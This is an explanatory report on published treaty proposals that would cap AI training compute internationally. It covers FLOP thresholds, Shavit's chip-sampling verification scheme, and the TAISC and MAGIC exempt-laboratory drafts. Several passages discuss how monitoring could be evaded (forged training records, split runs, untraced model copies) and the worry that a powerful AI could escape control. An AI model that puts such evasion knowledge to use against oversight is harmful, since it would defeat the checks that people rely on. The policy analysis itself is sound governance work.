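# Published Treaty Proposals for International Caps on Frontier Training Compute

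## What a training-compute cap is and how a treaty would apply it

A training-compute cap forbids anyone to train an AI system with more than a stated amount of computation. Since 2023, researchers, think tanks and campaign groups have published drafts and plans for international treaties built around such a cap. No government has adopted any of them. Most of the drafters worry that developers may build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans at most or all cognitive tasks, before anyone knows how to control it. A cap would stop the largest training runs, which the drafters expect to produce the most dangerous systems, and would leave smaller runs alone or put them under supervision.

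### Training, parameters and FLOP

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a fixed structure. DeepSeek-V3, a language model released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in December 2024, has 671 billion of them. Training sets these numbers. For a language model, a computer feeds in data, mostly text split into short pieces called tokens, measures the error in the model's predictions of the next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error slightly. It does this over trillions of tokens. The first and largest stage of training is called pre-training. Post-training is any later training, for instance on examples of good answers. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question, and it does not change the parameters.

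Training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. Training compute is the total number of these operations, while a chip's speed is the number it performs per second, written FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip, at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week.

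The same calculation works for a cap. Nvidia's H100, the chip that most people in the field now use for comparison, has a peak speed of about 990 trillion operations a second in half precision, a format that stores each number in 16 bits. A thousand H100s reach 9.9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so they would need about a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to perform 10^24 FLOP. Real runs are slower, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) assume 50 per cent utilisation when they estimate the cost of training runs in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At that rate, the same run would take about 23 days. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the company xAI used 246 million H100-hours and 5 × 10^26 FLOP to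 train its model Grok 4. Those figures imply about 57 per cent of peak speed, though both rest largely on vague public statements from xAI.

### Why drafters count computation

Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before it exists, so a rule that applies before training needs a proxy. Compute is suitable partly because a developer can calculate it in advance. Pre-training takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per token for each parameter in use, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the company could have calculated beforehand that pre-training would take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion).

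Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction errors shrink as its training compute grows, with data and parameters growing to match. Compute is a less reliable guide to practical abilities. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Smaller versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and scores jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying ability grows smoothly. Either way, a regulator who knows a model's training compute has only a rough idea of what the model will be able to do, a limitation critics have emphasized.

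The third consideration is that large training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) uses a phrase from earlier work to describe compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Authorities can detect it, in part because large runs use so much electricity (Epoch AI estimates 310 gigawatt-hours for training Grok 4). They can also deny it to people who break the rules, and they can count it. Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Algorithms have none of these properties, since anyone can copy them.

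Proposals and laws differ on which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They note that fine-tuning, a common form of post-training, usually adds around 1 per cent to the total, and that other companies often fine-tune the same model many times, so re-measuring each time would be impractical. The EU's AI Act counts everything meant to improve the model before release, including the generation of synthetic training data. A 2024 Californian bill, which the governor vetoed, would have treated a model as new once someone had fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Published estimates normally cover the final training run and leave out the experiments before it. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used less compute in the final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but probably more on developing GPT-5 overall. Drafters therefore have to define the training run carefully, because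 a developer allowed to split, repeat or relabel the work can stay under almost any cap.

### How large known models are

The table gives estimates from Epoch AI. The last column is a calculation of the time 1,000 H100s would need at half their peak speed.

| Model | Developer and release | Training compute (FLOP) | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenAI, February 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | about an hour |
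| GPT-3 | OpenAI, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 7 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 80 days |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 16 months |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta, July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.4 years |
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 32 years |

In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, though many developers publish little about how they train. When developers report a model's size and data, Epoch can calculate the compute much as in the DeepSeek example. When they don't, it sometimes infers the compute from benchmark scores. Epoch tested that method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch's tables list GPT-4.5 at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP in one place and 6.4 × 10^25 in another, so an outsider enforcing a limit of 10^26 could not have told from these figures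 whether OpenAI had crossed it.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated 5 November 2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. A single training run that used all of it at peak speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in about eleven minutes.

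### Thresholds that trigger duties and thresholds that forbid

Several governments already attach legal duties to training compute, but so far these have mainly been reporting and testing. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider may still sell the model, but it must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Companies had to tell the government about training runs above it, describe how they protected the model's parameters, and hand over the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harm. The order also set a separate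 threshold for large computing clusters, measured in operations per second.

President Trump revoked the order on entering office in January 2025. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 FLOP, xAI's Grok-3, to the following month. The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026, but according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the changes mainly postpone duties on high-risk systems and leave those on general-purpose models in place. Enforcement of the general-purpose rules was due to begin in August 2026. Epoch had identified 33 models above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. The Commission has the power to do so, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*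 (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's 2026 priorities. As of April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, and in September the threshold was still 10^25.

The treaty drafts go further, because most of them ban training above a certain level of compute. The drafts use various names for this level, which this report calls the "prohibition threshold". Many drafts also set a lower oversight threshold, above which a developer may train only with a licence, approval, audit or monitoring. The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring from 10^22. On the H100 arithmetic, a developer with a thousand chips running at half speed could train freely for about five hours, would need permission for anything longer, and would have to stop after 23 days. Some drafts have only an oversight threshold. Others let a joint international laboratory,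 a single multinational project, exceed the limit that binds everyone else.

Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the proposals published since 2023 and found that they generally set lower thresholds than domestic law does, from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Greater alarm is not the only reason. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds as a first filter, an easy way to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and argue that compute alone should generally not decide what a developer must do about the risk. If a filter catches too many models, the result is some extra testing, but if it catches too few, a dangerous model can get through. Scher and colleagues are mainly concerned with the second error. Because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and because they regard a threshold set too high as far worse than one set too low, they choose a conservative number and make it binding.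 Whether that is reasonable depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and a reader who puts the chance near zero will see the cap as a ban on harmless research.

Neither kind of threshold applies to inference. Answering one question takes far less compute than training a model, but a popular model answers so many questions that its total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. A treaty that capped only training would let everyone keep running existing models at any scale.

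### Algorithmic progress

A cap in FLOP is fixed, while the amount that developers can get out of each FLOP keeps growing. Researchers find better architectures, better training methods and better ways to use data, so that next year's model can match this year's on less compute. The standard way to express this is effective compute:

effective compute = actual compute × g^t

Here g is the yearly gain from better algorithms, expressed as a multiplier, and t is the number of years since the reference date. If g were 1, algorithms would not be improving and a FLOP would always produce the same capability. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that algorithmic progress in both image classifiers and language models has been equivalent to doubling compute every nine months, which makes g about 2.5. Estimates of g vary, and past gains may not continue at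 the same rate.

Under this formula, a fixed treaty threshold becomes looser every year. Most proposals therefore provide for regular revision, and the EU gave the Commission the power to amend its threshold partly to keep up with algorithmic improvements. Revision is harder among states than within one legal order, because a party that has just bought chips up to the old limit has a strong incentive to vote against a lower one.

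### What a treaty has to contain

A treaty binds states, and each state party (a state that has ratified or joined it) must then bind its own companies by domestic law. Researchers give several reasons for a treaty even though national regulation would be simpler. The chip supply chain crosses borders, the harms would too, and a country that regulates alone may fear falling behind. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

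Drafters most often turn to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 as a model, together with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) names both in its title. The NPT mainly obliges states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, while the five that had tested one before 1967 kept theirs and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. An AI treaty would similarly have to settle whether the countries and companies that already have the strongest models may keep them.

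The drafters must also set the conditions under which the treaty enters into force and becomes binding. The NPT entered into force in 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other signatories had ratified it. For a compute cap, which countries ratify matters more than how many, because a treaty without the United States and China would leave out most frontier training.

The AI treaty drafts would have parties verify compliance by accounting for chips, much as the IAEA accounts for uranium and plutonium. An inspector who knows how many chips a site holds, how fast they are and how long they ran can calculate the most FLOP the site could have performed. At peak speed, 3,200 H100s running for a year would reach 10^26 FLOP, but 32 would be enough for 10^24, so a lower cap means inspectors have to find smaller sites. Some drafts add challenge inspections, which are visits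 to a suspected site at another party's request, following the precedent of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

If inspectors find a violation, the IAEA's governing board can refer the state to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The responses in the AI treaty drafts range from sanctions and cutting off chip supplies to sabotage or military force. A state may also withdraw from the NPT on three months' notice if it judges that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear device in 2006. A similar clause in a compute treaty would give the other parties much less time to respond. In three months, a data centre the size of Colossus 2 running at half its peak speed could perform about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times the estimated training compute of Grok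 4.

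## The 2023 calls for a worldwide ceiling on training compute

The first widely noticed demand to stop large training runs went to companies. In March 2023, within weeks of GPT-4's release, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent researchers in the field, also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, a notice from Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. The letter's web page now shows 31,810 signatures.

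### From a pause by companies to a ceiling for states

The signatories cited OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast the compute behind new models grows, and argued that this point had come. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". They wanted laboratories and outside experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols that independent auditors would check. If the companies could not arrange a pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for safety research.

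The letter contained no treaty text and no figure in FLOP. "More powerful than GPT-4" describes what a system can do, which nobody can measure before training it. Two days after the press coverage, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) described the target as models "larger than GPT-4". This is a different test, because a smaller model can be more capable than a larger one. The FAQs added that the pause would not affect other AI research or systems already on the market. Neither wording gave developers a compute threshold to check a training run against. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute, so outsiders could only estimate it.

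No leading laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Developers went on to larger training runs, reaching about 24 times GPT-4's estimated compute with Grok 4. Governments responded with other measures. Scholefield and colleagues list summits in Britain, South Korea and France, and AI safety institutes or similar bodies in seven jurisdictions. The institute's later appeal, a 2025 statement with more than 134,000 signatures, again bases its limit on what a system can do. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and strong public support for building it.

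The demand on states came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had refused to sign the call for a six-month pause. He co-founded MIRI, the institute behind the 2025 draft. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in TIME on 29 March 2023, argued that a six-month pause would be better than none but that its backers were asking for too little. Yudkowsky was less concerned with AI that competes with humans than with what happens after it surpasses them. He argued that we would need scientific insights that nobody has to survive building something much smarter than ourselves, and that six months would not produce them.

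He therefore called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium. Governments would shut down the large clusters of AI chips and limit the compute anyone could use to train a system, with no exception for governments or militaries. They would lower this ceiling as training methods improved. They would immediately make agreements to keep the banned work from moving abroad, and they would track every AI chip sold. He wanted them to be willing to destroy by airstrike any large cluster built by a country outside the agreement.

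Yudkowsky gave neither a starting figure nor a rate of decline, but the rate can be derived from the formula for effective compute. To keep effective compute constant, a ceiling of C must fall to C / g^t after t years, where g is the yearly gain from better algorithms. If the ceiling had started in 2023 at GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP and g were 2.5, it would fall to about 1.3 × 10^24 by 2026, less than half of what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3. By 2028 it would be about 2 × 10^23, less than GPT-3 used. Such a ceiling holds capability constant only if regulators estimate g correctly, and it eventually prohibits training runs that were ordinary in earlier years.

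### The objection to enforcement by force

Near the end of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. This drew far more attention than the ceiling did. Futurism summed up his remedy as shutting AI down "by any means necessary". Readers also argued about it on the Effective Altruism Forum, which carried a copy of the article. One objected that a very prominent member of the community was now asking governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes, even against nuclear powers. The reader saw this as naive utilitarianism, the habit of accepting any act, however extreme, if a calculation of its consequences favours it.

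Yudkowsky explained in the essay why he stated the demand openly. He wrote that people who hear about the danger for the first time and sensibly conclude that the work should stop deserve an honest account of what stopping it would take. He also thought that policymakers would accept so large a demand only if they realised that carrying on as usual would kill their own children. These reasons don't address the reader's objection, which is about whether anyone should act on such a calculation at all.

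The calculation compares the chance that a strike leads to nuclear war with the amount by which destroying one cluster lowers the chance of human extinction. Yudkowsky thinks extinction is close to certain if the work continues, so he can accept a considerable risk of war. Someone who puts extinction at one per cent, or who expects another cluster to appear elsewhere the following year, would reach the opposite answer by the same method. A credible threat of a strike might also prevent clusters from being built, so that no strike took place, but a nuclear-armed state can make threats of its own.

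### How an inspector could check a ceiling

Yudkowsky wanted governments to track chips but did not explain how they would find out what the chips were being used for. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), published the same month, gave a first technical design for this. (Chinchilla is a DeepMind language model.) Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, asked how one party could check that another was following an agreed rule on training, such as a ban on runs above a certain amount of compute, a restriction on training data, or a test the finished model must not pass. He did not argue for any particular limit.

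1. **On the chip.** Built-in software saves a copy of the model parameters in the chip's memory at random moments, and records a short cryptographic fingerprint of the copy. The timing must be random, or the owner could swap in harmless parameters just before each scheduled copy.
2. **At the data centre.** The developer keeps a record of each training run: the data in order, the settings, and the parameters at intervals. An inspector who finds a fingerprint asks for the record that explains it, then reruns short segments to see whether they produce what the developer claims. The reruns take place on a sealed cluster that both sides trust, so the inspector never sees the data or the model.
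3. **In the supply chain.** Governments keep a directory of who owns each chip, starting at the factories. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips of the required kind.

Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips, looking for fingerprints and for signs of physical tampering. The sample can be small because a large run needs many chips. If a fraction q of an owner's chips carry evidence of a forbidden run, the chance that s random inspections all miss it is (1 − q)^s, so an inspector who wants a 90 per cent chance of success needs

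(1 − q)^s ≤ 0.1

An owner of 100,000 H100s would need about 386 of them, or 0.39 per cent, to reach a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 30 days, assuming Shavit's round figure of 10^15 operations a second per chip and perfect use of the hardware. If each chip saves a copy every ten days on average, it has a 95 per cent chance of holding at least one after a month, so q, the share of all chips that hold a copy from the run, is about 0.37 per cent. The inspector must then check about 630 chips a month, or 7,600 a year. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, the yearly number falls to about 760.

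Shavit also estimated the staff needed for a worldwide regime. To catch runs of 10^25 FLOP among ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 chips a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. By Shavit's arithmetic, a limit of 10^24 would require about 2,300 inspectors. If the ceiling fell by a factor of 2.5 each year, the number of inspections would rise by the same factor, even if the number of chips stayed constant.

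A copy of a model saved before a training run reaches the limit does not prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's figures for the guarantee therefore cover runs that reach twice the limit. To catch smaller violations, an inspector has to set a lower detection target and sample more.

The second part of the scheme is the least secure because it depends on an unsolved research problem. The developer knows the true history of the run and may be willing to use more compute to forge a record than it used for the run itself. Earlier methods for checking such records assumed a weaker adversary, and researchers had already found ways to fool them. Shavit suggested that developers commit to their data and settings before training starts, when they cannot yet know which parameters a chip will save. He noted that it was unclear how to extend this to forms of reinforcement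 learning in which the run generates its own training data.

The system would also have gaps in coverage. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them all. The built-in software also cannot easily tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so Shavit would at first leave some chips outside the system. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy it without leaving a trace on the monitored chips.

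Shavit's system works only with the continuing consent of the inspected state. He presented this as an advantage because it respects sovereignty, as nuclear agreements do. The system does not address countries that never join, the case for which Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes. It could make joining more attractive, however, since a government that can check its rival's chips has less reason to race.

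### Certifying states instead of capping runs

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) proposed using trade to bring states into an international arrangement. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would examine each country's regulation of AI and certify the countries that met a common minimum. Certified states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialised chips. Licensing companies and approving training runs would remain the job of national regulators.

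The proposal is modeled on civil aviation. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each state supervises its airlines, and the United States can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues gave another reason for keeping international inspectors out of companies: inspectors who examined the leading laboratories closely would learn how to build the most advanced systems and might pass that knowledge on. They also suggested making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Governments often fail to punish violators because each would rather leave the burden to others, but a punishment already in domestic law takes effect unless someone makes the effort to stop it.

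The report suggests, as one possible standard, that certified states license any frontier model trained with more than, "e.g.", 10^24 FLOP. GPT-4 would have needed a licence, but GPT-3 would not. Developers would describe the training method, data and hardware beforehand, and they or a third party would assess the risks. Regulators would check that the run took place on the stated hardware, for which the report cites Shavit. Firms that train at scale and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would also need licences. Under these example thresholds, a data centre with slightly fewer than 1,000 H100s, running at half speed, could complete a 10^24 FLOP run in a little over three weeks without having to report it.

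Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the FLOP figure as algorithms improved. They noted that regulators would need to know how efficient the best algorithms had become to decide how far to move it, and that developers keep this secret. Yudkowsky's falling ceiling has the same problem. A company that had found a way to train ten times more efficiently would not want to tell an international body that includes its rivals' governments. Regulators might get round this by comparing models' compute with their test scores, which would reveal the gain in efficiency without the method behind it.

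The proposal covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues thought military AI should have its own rules, because arms control is slow and private companies were producing most of the leading models. Exempting military AI makes the plan easier to start, but it would also let a government continue a restricted project under military control. Yudkowsky ruled out this exemption. Similar regimes offer some encouragement. The share of countries complying with the recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, rose from 36 per cent in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. However, Trager and colleagues concede that the effect on money laundering itself is hard to measure. They also warn that if a few major markets left, others might follow.

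### What later drafters kept

The MIRI draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, as does *Article IV* of the draft treaty on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Article IV* also sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. Trager and colleagues had proposed licensing, not banning, training above 10^24 FLOP, and the shared figure does not show that the drafters took it from them.

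The draft treaty keeps a looser form of Yudkowsky's falling ceiling. It gives a technical secretariat the power to change the thresholds, so the ceiling falls only if officials decide to lower it. The proposals for tracking chips changed less. Trager and colleagues had recommended exploring a registry that gives every specialised chip its own identity number, similar to the directory Shavit needed for his sampling, and later drafters also rely on knowing where the chips are.

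Drafting a treaty that covers every country proved harder. The draft on the book's website requires each party to stop every person and company in its jurisdiction from training above the limit, but it would not bind states that stay out. *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, by Trager, Kreps and Harack, would start with as few as a handful of major states and rely on the trade restrictions to bring in the rest. The campaign group PauseAI has since turned the demand for a pause into its own treaty proposal. Also in 2023, other drafters accepted a ceiling for every state and company except a single international laboratory.

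## Drafts that exempt one international laboratory: TAISC and MAGIC (2023)

By the end of October 2023, two groups had published plans that would let a single multinational laboratory keep training large models after everyone else had to stop. Tolga Bilge, a British forecaster and mathematics student at the University of Bergen, was the lead author of the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC). Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. The plans differ most in whether they also limit the laboratory.

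### TAISC and its open letter

According to a review by Scholefield and colleagues, TAISC would allow only a Joint AI Safety Laboratory (JAISL) to train models above 10^23 FLOP and would prohibit everyone, including JAISL, from training above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Besides developing models, JAISL would do research on safety and on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. The treaty would also create an International AI Safety and Cooperation Commission.

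The lower figure is strict. A thousand H100s running at half speed would reach it in a little over two days, and OpenAI used about three times as much compute to train GPT-3 in 2020. The upper figure is about a fifth above Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. JAISL could therefore have trained models with about as much compute as GPT-4, but not as much as Llama 3.1-405B.

Bilge also led an open letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, timed for Britain's AI safety summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. The signatories asked for international compute thresholds, with a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improve. They also wanted a "CERN for AI Safety", named after the European particle physics laboratory, and a commission to monitor compliance. People would have access to safe models through APIs, which let outside software query a model that stays on its owner's computers. The signatories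 thought this access would weaken the incentive to race.

According to PR Newswire's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023), the signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, Luke Muehlhauser, who sat on the board of Anthropic, and Yi Zeng, a Chinese AI researcher who had recently briefed the UN Security Council. The letter's list of treaty components gives no numbers for the thresholds, so their signatures do not amount to support for TAISC's figures. Bengio's accompanying statement was milder than the treaty. He wanted governments to agree that companies building systems above some level of compute should be "demonstrably safe", which would let a company continue if it could show this. The signatories also asked the summit to set up a working group on a treaty, but the summit ended with a plan for testing new models instead.

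### MAGIC

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of compute. It suggests a limit of 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of GPT-4's estimated training compute. It also sketches a scheme with two thresholds, a "Frontier Threshold" for oversight and a higher "Horizon Threshold" for prohibition. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, could continue as before.

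Member states would order cloud companies to block any training run above the limit, and would check one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' runs. The method works less well for Google, Meta or xAI, because they train models in their own data centres and would have to block their own runs. Because the drafters expected chips to become cheaper and easier to obtain, members would trace them through a chip directory of the kind Shavit proposed, and would refuse to export chips, chip designs or manufacturing equipment to states outside the agreement.

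Researchers in the laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and redesign them to make it easier to interpret them and set reliable limits on what they can do. Once the researchers had proved a model of existing capability safe, they would move slowly to more capable ones. If they could not prove it, they would stop and wait for new evidence. The drafters expected the first products to be narrow scientific systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, with general-purpose systems coming later.

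The security rules resemble those of a weapons programme. MAGIC would keep its systems off the internet and divide its scientists into groups that work separately. Staff would undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, face prison for disclosing secrets, and be barred from similar work after leaving. The drafters suggest placing MAGIC in a neutral country such as Singapore. They cite the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that secrecy on this scale is possible. But Soviet intelligence had sources inside that project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, which weakens the precedent for an organisation whose rivals include states.

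Any country could join and share the benefits, but only selected scientists would take part in the most sensitive research. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside the question of whether governments would agree to this. They think the plan could plausibly start with national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries that oversee most advanced development, followed by a treaty.

### The argument for an exempt laboratory

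The drafters' main argument, which Miotti and Akash Wasil make in *Taking control* (2023), is that under a global cap MAGIC could study how to control very powerful systems without being locked into a race. Hausenloy and colleagues explain that a race would undermine such research because safer designs carry a "safety tax". An unrestricted model with access to more compute and to the internet is more capable and easier to sell, so a company that builds a safer model loses business to one that does not. If nobody else may build large models, the laboratory can use safer designs without losing out to competitors.

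Hausenloy and colleagues compare safer AI designs to unleaded petrol, which was less competitive than leaded petrol until governments phased out the leaded kind. But refiners already knew how to make unleaded petrol, and nobody yet knows how to build a powerful AI system with guaranteed limits. Hausenloy and colleagues say there is little empirical evidence for safer designs, and claim only that they seem possible in theory. Their comparisons with CERN and with ITER, the multinational fusion experiment in France, also have a weakness. Those laboratories have few rivals mainly because their machines cost so much, whereas MAGIC's monopoly would depend on law. The drafters cite the researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that probably about 30 organisations could gather enough chips to train a leading model.

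A laboratory might also help persuade states to join the treaty. A country with no AI industry of its own would gain a say in how the technology develops and a share of the results, which cost almost nothing to copy. Scholefield and colleagues also cite the suggestion that a research programme could attract technical experts to the institutions that enforce the treaty. But they consider trade and benefit-sharing more promising incentives than joint research, and their own proposed treaty exempts no laboratory.

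### If crossing the line is dangerous, it is dangerous for everyone

In November 2023 Miotti and Wasil published a draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which incorporates some principles from TAISC. A reader on an online forum noticed that the draft did not mention MAGIC and argued that it should continue to leave it out. The reader wrote that the reason for a cap is that nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and that this applies to an international body as much as to OpenAI or the American military.

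The reader argued that if the limit is so low that exceeding it is certainly safe, states will want to exceed it for important projects, and that if it is high enough that nobody can be sure, exceeding it is not safe for MAGIC either. The reader also thought the public could accept a limit with no exceptions, but would not accept being told that a more responsible group will do the dangerous work and that the public cannot control it.

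Hausenloy and colleagues had already partly answered this in describing how MAGIC would work. They want it to build models as safely as possible, with no pressure to build the most powerful ones quickly, and they want staff to abort training at signs of dangerous capabilities. On this view, the danger depends partly on how a developer trains a model, so an unhurried laboratory runs less risk than a hurried one using the same number of FLOP. Security against theft does not address the reader's main worry, that the system itself will escape control.

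A defender of the exemption can also grant that the danger is the same for everyone and argue from the number of attempts. Suppose that each run above the limit has a probability p of ending in catastrophe, whoever carries it out, and that the runs are independent. The total risk from n runs is then

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 per cent, fifty runs by competing companies carry a risk of about 39 per cent, and two runs by a single laboratory carry a risk of about 2 per cent. If p is 90 per cent, two runs already carry a risk of 99 per cent, and the exemption achieves almost nothing. (Real runs would not be independent, since developers use similar methods, so having fewer of them would help less than these figures suggest.) A ban with no exemption would reduce the risk to zero for as long as it held. Even if p is 1 per cent, then, a defender of the exemption must also believe either that the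 research is worth the remaining 2 per cent risk or that states would abandon a ban that offered them no laboratory. The dispute is partly about p and partly about how long governments would tolerate a complete ban.

MAGIC's safety depends more on its rule for stopping than on its security. The rule requires proof of safety, which nobody can currently provide. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British government's AI institute as saying that evaluations cannot currently be used to certify that a system is safe. If MAGIC applied the rule literally, it would stay at GPT-4's level indefinitely, and most of the objection would no longer apply. But its members, having paid for the laboratory and given up their own large models in the expectation of results, might press its staff to accept weaker evidence. Hausenloy and colleagues do not specify who would judge the proof.

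### Whether TAISC's second limit answers the objection

TAISC relies less on the laboratory's judgement than MAGIC does, because JAISL may not exceed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP however confident its scientists are. Inspectors can check a compute limit more easily than a claim of safety. The limit also partly answers the objection to exempting a laboratory, since no one may train above it. It was cautious for 2023, because companies had already trained and sold a model of about that size without a catastrophe.

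The limit resolves the objection only if it falls over time. If algorithms improve by a factor of 2.5 a year, a run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would have the same effective compute as one of 3.9 × 10^26 in 2023, nearly 19 times GPT-4's estimated total. TAISC's upper threshold is 250 times its lower one, and six years of such progress would multiply effective compute by about 244. By 2029, if the thresholds had not changed, an ordinary company could legally train a model roughly as capable as the strongest one TAISC would have allowed anyone to train in 2023.

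The open letter's signatories wanted a procedure for lowering thresholds, and Hausenloy and colleagues also say that MAGIC should lower its threshold as algorithms improve. An exempt laboratory could help, because its researchers would know how efficient the best methods had become, information that companies keep secret. But Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a safer design might come from a technique that gets the same capability out of a smaller model. If the technique became public, others could use it to make the largest existing models much stronger. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore vet MAGIC's research before sharing it even with scientists from member countries.

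Grok 4's estimated training compute is 20 times TAISC's upper limit, so a JAISL that opened now would train models well below the scale companies have already reached. An accident in the laboratory would be less likely, but the laboratory would also be less useful, because its scientists could study the largest systems only if companies handed over models they had already trained.

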